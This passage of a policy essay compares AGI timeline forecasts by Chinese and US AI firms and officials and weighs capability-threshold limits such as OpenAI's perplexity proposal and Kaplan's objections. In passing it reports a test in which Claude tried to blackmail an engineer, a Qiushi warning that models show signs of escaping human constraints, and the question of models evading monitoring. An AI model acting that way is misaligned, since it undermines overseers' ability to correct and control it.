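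The round may also have reduced poaching directly. Tencent hired Wang Bingxuan and then invested in DeepSeek, so it now has a reason not to poach from the team. 凤凰网 makes the same point about DeepSeek's investors in general. The options therefore deserve only part of the credit, and a few quiet months are too short a period to show whether the team will stay together for the many years it may need.

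The long horizon probably helped DeepSeek keep researchers. Without it, more people might have left before the funding round, when rivals could offer shares with a known price. It may also explain why most of those who left joined other companies or returned to universities instead of founding startups. Another possible reason is DeepSeek's flat structure, which produced few managers with teams of their own.

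### ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba

In January 2025, ByteDance's Seed team, which develops the company's AI models, started Seed Edge, a program for longer-term and riskier research on AGI. Chinese media reported that members would have their own computing power and less frequent performance reviews. ByteDance gives this freedom to a separate group, while DeepSeek gives it to every researcher for half of their time.

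Nearly 70 technical staff left the Seed team in the year to November 2026, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). This count covers all of Seed, so it doesn't show whether Seed Edge kept its members better than the rest of the team. A recruiter quoted by 凤凰网 said ByteDance's losses look large partly because it employs so many AI staff.

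Moonshot has relied more openly on money. In his letter to staff at the end of 2025, Yang Zhilin said average incentive pay would double in 2026 and the company would buy back more employee options. Buybacks let employees turn options into cash without waiting for a listing or for AGI. The former head of AI search for Moonshot's Kimi still left to start a company.

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, left Alibaba less than six months after Eddie Wu's Apsara speech. He gave no reason in his farewell post. Two months later he started a company working on world models and AI for robots, which investors valued at $2 billion before it had a product, 凤凰网 reported. The company fits his forecast at AGI-Next about agents and robots, so he may have left to work on what he thought would matter soon, though the valuation was also a strong incentive.

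A headhunter told 凤凰网 that before resigning, some senior employees quietly find out how much funding venture capitalists would give them. If the figure is too low, they stay in their well-paid jobs. For these people, the important date is when investors will become less generous to new AI companies.

### The eve of AGI

DeepSeek recruits with urgency too. "Humanity is on the eve of AGI," it wrote in a hiring notice on June 25, 2026, as translated in Yicai's *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*. The Chinese text, quoted by 凤凰网, invites applicants to sit in the front row of the era and witness the birth of a new epoch. About a month earlier, Liang had declined to give investors a date.

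The notice gets a 1 on the precision scale, like Altman's later remark about the eve of the singularity. In it, DeepSeek tells applicants to come now but gives no year that could turn out to be wrong. One of the 33 kinds of job it lists has the opposite appeal, since these "Frontier" researchers would work on continual learning, self-improvement and new paradigms. DeepSeek could therefore attract both people who are afraid of missing AGI and people who want years to think about it.

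DeepSeek may find the second group harder to satisfy as it grows. The June notice promised to at least double the size of every department. In September DeepSeek advertised about 150 more jobs, all in engineering rather than research, according to Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*. Liang had already told investors that some departments would need a strict hierarchy, which he was starting to introduce. He expected others to stay loose and flat, which may be enough to protect the half of researchers' time that is free of assigned work. If assigned work takes over that half too, DeepSeek will depend more on stock options to keep them.

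## How dates enter policy in Washington and Beijing

In February 2025, the White House asked the public for ideas for a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6 that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The Chinese government has published target years for AI since 2017, but they are for industry and adoption, not AGI.

### How a forecast became firmer

Because of "as soon as", that sentence gets only a 1 on the precision scale. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic made a stronger claim, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so that claim gets a 4. On its website, Anthropic dropped the "could" and wrote that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

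The website credited this forecast to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, although he had written there that powerful AI might take much longer. Semafor then reported that Amodei expected such systems to reach consumers as early as the next year, although Anthropic had written only about when they would exist. Anyone in Washington who read either would have found a firmer or more dramatic forecast than Anthropic's formal advice gave for the same years.

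### Which requests needed the date

Anthropic made six groups of requests. The last column of the table gives my own view of how well each would hold up if powerful AI came much later.

| Request | Time Anthropic gave | If powerful AI came in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New power for the AI industry | 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Still needed if models keep growing |
| Government testing of AI models | Dramatic advances over the next 2–4 years | Useful but less urgent |
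| Tighter export controls on chips | None | Much weaker case |
| Better security at AI companies | None | Still useful |
| More AI in federal agencies | None | Unaffected, since existing models would do |
| Better data on AI and jobs | Visible effects from 2025 | Still useful |

The most precise deadline was for electricity. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts, so 50 gigawatts would be enough to train ten such models. The calculation depends on how fast models grow. Developers whose 2027 models needed that much electricity would need the power plants even if those models could not match a Nobel laureate.

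The request on chips had no deadline, yet it depends most on when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic wanted the government to control the H20, a chip that Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Such controls limit China only until it can make equivalent chips itself. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) mentions congressional projections that China will be able to match Nvidia's stronger H200 in 2028. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the controls have to work only until then. If it arrives in 2035, China could have had good chips of its own for seven years, and the controls might have encouraged it to develop them sooner.

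The US government restricted exports of the H20 chip in April 2025 but reversed course in July, the month it published its AI plan. Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own advice. It praised the faster permits for data centers and power, but still wanted strict export controls. Anthropic therefore got what it wanted on electricity but not on chips, where the date of powerful AI mattered far more. Even the permits owed little to Anthropic, because Trump had made energy supply a priority from his first day in office.

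### Dates in front of Congress

In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that in two to three years AI might be able to fill in the missing steps in making biological weapons, which would let many more people carry out large attacks. He used this forecast, which was about a danger rather than AGI, to argue for testing new models. The three years ended in July 2026. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still described biological risks as something that "may soon follow". His warning looks somewhat early, though safeguards that companies added in the meantime may be part of the reason.

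In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave the company's newer date to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. IT Brew (2025) reported that he believed companies could build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he told members that the United States could win the race to build it but also had to get safety right. The electricity target also came up again, with witnesses suggesting that the country aim for 50 gigawatts of new capacity by 2027, according to Nimitz Tech's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

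Some members took AGI very seriously, but apparently not because of its predicted date. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress. Wildeford reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix*. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer.

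Dates also reach Congress through witnesses who don't work for the companies. In 2025 a witness from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quoted Amodei, Altman and Hassabis to a House Judiciary subcommittee. Altman had said that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term". The witness argued that the government should protect the companies' trade secrets and understand what they were building. In quoting Amodei, the witness left out his condition about chips and money, much as headlines do.

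Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, gave a similar date in March 2025. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that he expected systems that fit the term AGI in the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He may have based this view on what he saw in government rather than on the companies' views. By then he had left office and could no longer act on his prediction.

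### Officials who rejected a near date

On August 9, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. He wrote that the "doomers" had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He allowed that "this could change", Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Fortune (2025) placed him between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Amodei, who were arguing publicly about the future of AI.

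Sacks's evidence is about how AGI might arrive and doesn't show when, since five companies could stay level with one another until they reach AGI in 2030. Altman and Liang both expect a gradual process, but neither concludes that AGI is far off.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and wrote that events had disproved the idea of AGI arriving soon. Events could not yet have disproved the forecasts of Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, because even the earliest range, Amodei's 2026–2027, had not begun. A disappointing year can be a reason to doubt a forecast for the next one, but it doesn't disprove it.

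The slower view suited an administration that wanted light regulation and more sales of American technology abroad, just as a prediction that AGI will arrive soon suits a company that wants export controls. This is only an inference about motive, and Sacks described the competition between companies accurately.

### Rules that wait for a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that dates had persuaded so few policymakers because AI companies could see where the trend was heading, while people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something closer to a consumer app. He also conceded that laws written too early might have missed the real risks and created pointless work. Anthropic had therefore spent 2025 supporting laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests.

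Amodei thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had changed this by making the danger visible. He now wanted rules like those for aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. He still gave a time, writing that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two. But the rules he proposed would depend on a model's size and test results, whatever the year.

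President Trump's executive order of June 2026 has a similar trigger. It calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. Because the timing depends on a company's release plans, an administration whose advisers had dismissed imminent AGI could adopt the framework without changing its mind. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step.

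If the government waits for proof, it starts late. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei worried that the measures of 2026 were already at least a year behind the technology.

### Beijing's own calendar

China's cabinet, the State Council, set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in its AI development plan of July 2017. In August 2025 it added goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 in its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government.

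| Policy | Year | Main goal | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | 2020 | Keep pace with the world's leaders | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan |
| 2017 plan | 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | Above 400 billion yuan |
| 2017 plan | 2030 | Become the world's main center of AI innovation | Above 1 trillion yuan |
| AI Plus | 2027 | Deep use of AI in key areas | Adoption of smart devices, agents and similar tools above 70% |
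| AI Plus | 2030 | AI as a major source of growth | Adoption above 90% |
| AI Plus | 2035 | A new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" | No percentage |

A country could meet these targets without AGI. In January 2026 China's industry ministry estimated that the core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, above the target for 2030. A few months later, Liang was telling investors that models still could not learn on the job. Adoption could reach 90% if nearly everyone used an ordinary assistant on their phone. AGI could also arrive in 2029 and adoption could still be below 90% a year later, because companies and public offices take time to change how they work.

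China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 comes closest to a goal for AGI, but it depends on how China compares with other countries. China could meet it without AGI if nobody had AGI by then. If an American company had built AGI in 2029, China would probably miss the goal even with a thriving AI industry.

In their October 2025 proposals for China's current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Party's leaders called for fully implementing AI Plus and for AI to change how scientists do research. They listed embodied AI among the industries of the future, alongside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain–computer interfaces, but gave no date for AGI.

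In November 2026, Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published an essay with a much more alarmed tone. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that at least some people close to the leadership take very advanced AI seriously, but the government has not set a target year for AGI in response.

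The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that Beijing puts long-term development first and that the idea of a race to AGI is misleading. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University partly agrees, saying in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that China puts more emphasis on connecting technical breakthroughs to industry and national goals. But she considers it too simple to say that America cares about technology and China about applications, since China is also investing in frontier models and chips.

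### Would a date get ahead of the Party?

One explanation for the missing dates is that Chinese executives don't want to announce a national milestone before the Party does. The best evidence would be an executive saying so, or an official punishing or censoring someone for predicting when AGI will arrive. Neither appears in the public record of the leaders in this comparison.

Executives have reasons to be careful. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech, and days later they halted the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group. Eddie Wu, who now runs Alibaba, almost certainly remembers this. But criticizing regulators is very different from predicting when a technology will arrive, and the posts that preceded Liang's frustration in July 2026 were about competition between China and the United States, not AGI.

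Other evidence counts against the explanation. Liang gave his answer of "two, five, or ten years" in July 2024. Six months later he attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and in February 2025 he joined other business leaders at a meeting with Xi Jinping. Talking about AGI was not taboo either. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to its development, and the next month the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. (The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so these officials may have meant something less ambitious.) The government has no official date for AGI, so an executive who named one would not contradict the government. Liang gave no date even in his closed meeting with investors.

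The rival explanation is that Chinese companies would gain nothing from officials by predicting a date. Graylin found that local governments offer companies office space, some computing power and access to senior leaders. Those leaders' superiors judge them on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor who wants a promotion in 2028 would gain little from a promise of AGI in 2030, but a new factory or a few hundred jobs would help right away.

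A near date might even do harm, because Chinese laboratories, according to Graylin, generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". To an official responsible for jobs and stability, a forecast of AGI in 2030 is also a forecast of when many people could lose their jobs. Executives would then have a political reason to avoid giving dates, but it would come from officials' ordinary incentives, not from deference to the Party's timetable.

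The rival explanation fits more of the evidence. It explains why Liang was willing to give dates for progress on Chinese chips, which officials care about a great deal, but not why he gave no date to investors. The evidence is also incomplete. Anthropic published its advice to the White House, while Chinese executives mostly talk to officials in private, so if some of them do give Beijing dates, outsiders would probably not know.

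### Limits tied to capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a policy that would not need a date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

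Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which also falls as prediction improves. They take the measurement after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Pachocki thinks most later techniques only harness the intelligence this stage produces.

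A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit OpenAI proposes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

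The idea is partly an old one. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. That month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which he co-wrote, opened with a ten-year forecast and proposed strict oversight above a capability threshold and much lighter rules below it. The 2026 version also came with a forecast. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. Both proposals use the date as a reason to act soon but base the rule on what a model can do.

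### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He supported sharing such measurements and published Anthropic's own, but thought loss alone would make a poor limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

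| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Governments have had a similar problem with limits on computing power. Epoch AI notes that pretraining used 90–99% of training compute when European officials drafted the EU's AI Act, but companies now rely much more on other methods.

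Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by adjusting training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

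The first objection is very strong against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, as Kaplan acknowledged. Kaplan also wrote that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do. A low loss could therefore be a warning that a model is at least fairly capable, even though a high loss would not show that it is safe.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity might slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a dangerous ability that is two years away at today's pace would be nearly four years away under a cap, or between about 2.7 and 5.7 years away across the confidence interval. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading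 companies, which would work much harder on other methods if a cap blocked the usual one.

Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies, because outsiders can't test models they have no access to.

### Agreeing on a level instead of a year

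A federal law requiring outside testing of the most advanced AI from January 2029 would start too late if powerful AI arrived in 2027. If it arrived in 2035, companies would have spent six years on tests that might have been unnecessary. A law that applied once a model reached a certain level of capability would start at the right time in both cases, provided the level was well chosen. Amodei and Hassabis could support such a law without agreeing on a date. Someone who thinks AGI will never come could support it too, because a threshold that no model reaches would cost companies very little.

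Anthropic has already tried a small rule of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and said that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the voluntary wait hopelessly short. If AI needed six more generations to become truly dangerous, as Häggström supposed for illustration, the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total, while the proposed legal minimum of 60 days would add about a year.

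A policy triggered by a threshold still requires some forecasting. If a testing agency needs two years to hire experts and build secure facilities, the government has to start two years before the first model reaches the threshold. It must judge whether a model is likely to do so within two years, but it doesn't need to predict whether this will happen in 2030 or 2035. Starting early was the sensible part of Anthropic's request in March 2025 that the government prepare to test models before deciding whether to require the tests.

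People would still disagree about where to put the limit and how to measure it, much as they disagree about how to define AGI. But an auditor can check a company's published test score for today's model right away, instead of having to wait until 2030 to check a prediction for that year.

Thresholds could also suit Chinese companies that describe stages instead of naming years. Liang's fourth step, a model that develops its own successor, is very close to what Amodei and Kaplan want to keep under human control. DeepSeek could accept a limit at that step without saying when it expects to get there. It is less clear whether Beijing would support one. Graylin reported from Shanghai in July 2026 that regulators cared mainly about information security, and that proposals about losing control of AI were unlikely to gain support. The Qiushi essay suggests that this may be changing. Several people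 Graylin met in Shanghai also volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluations modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
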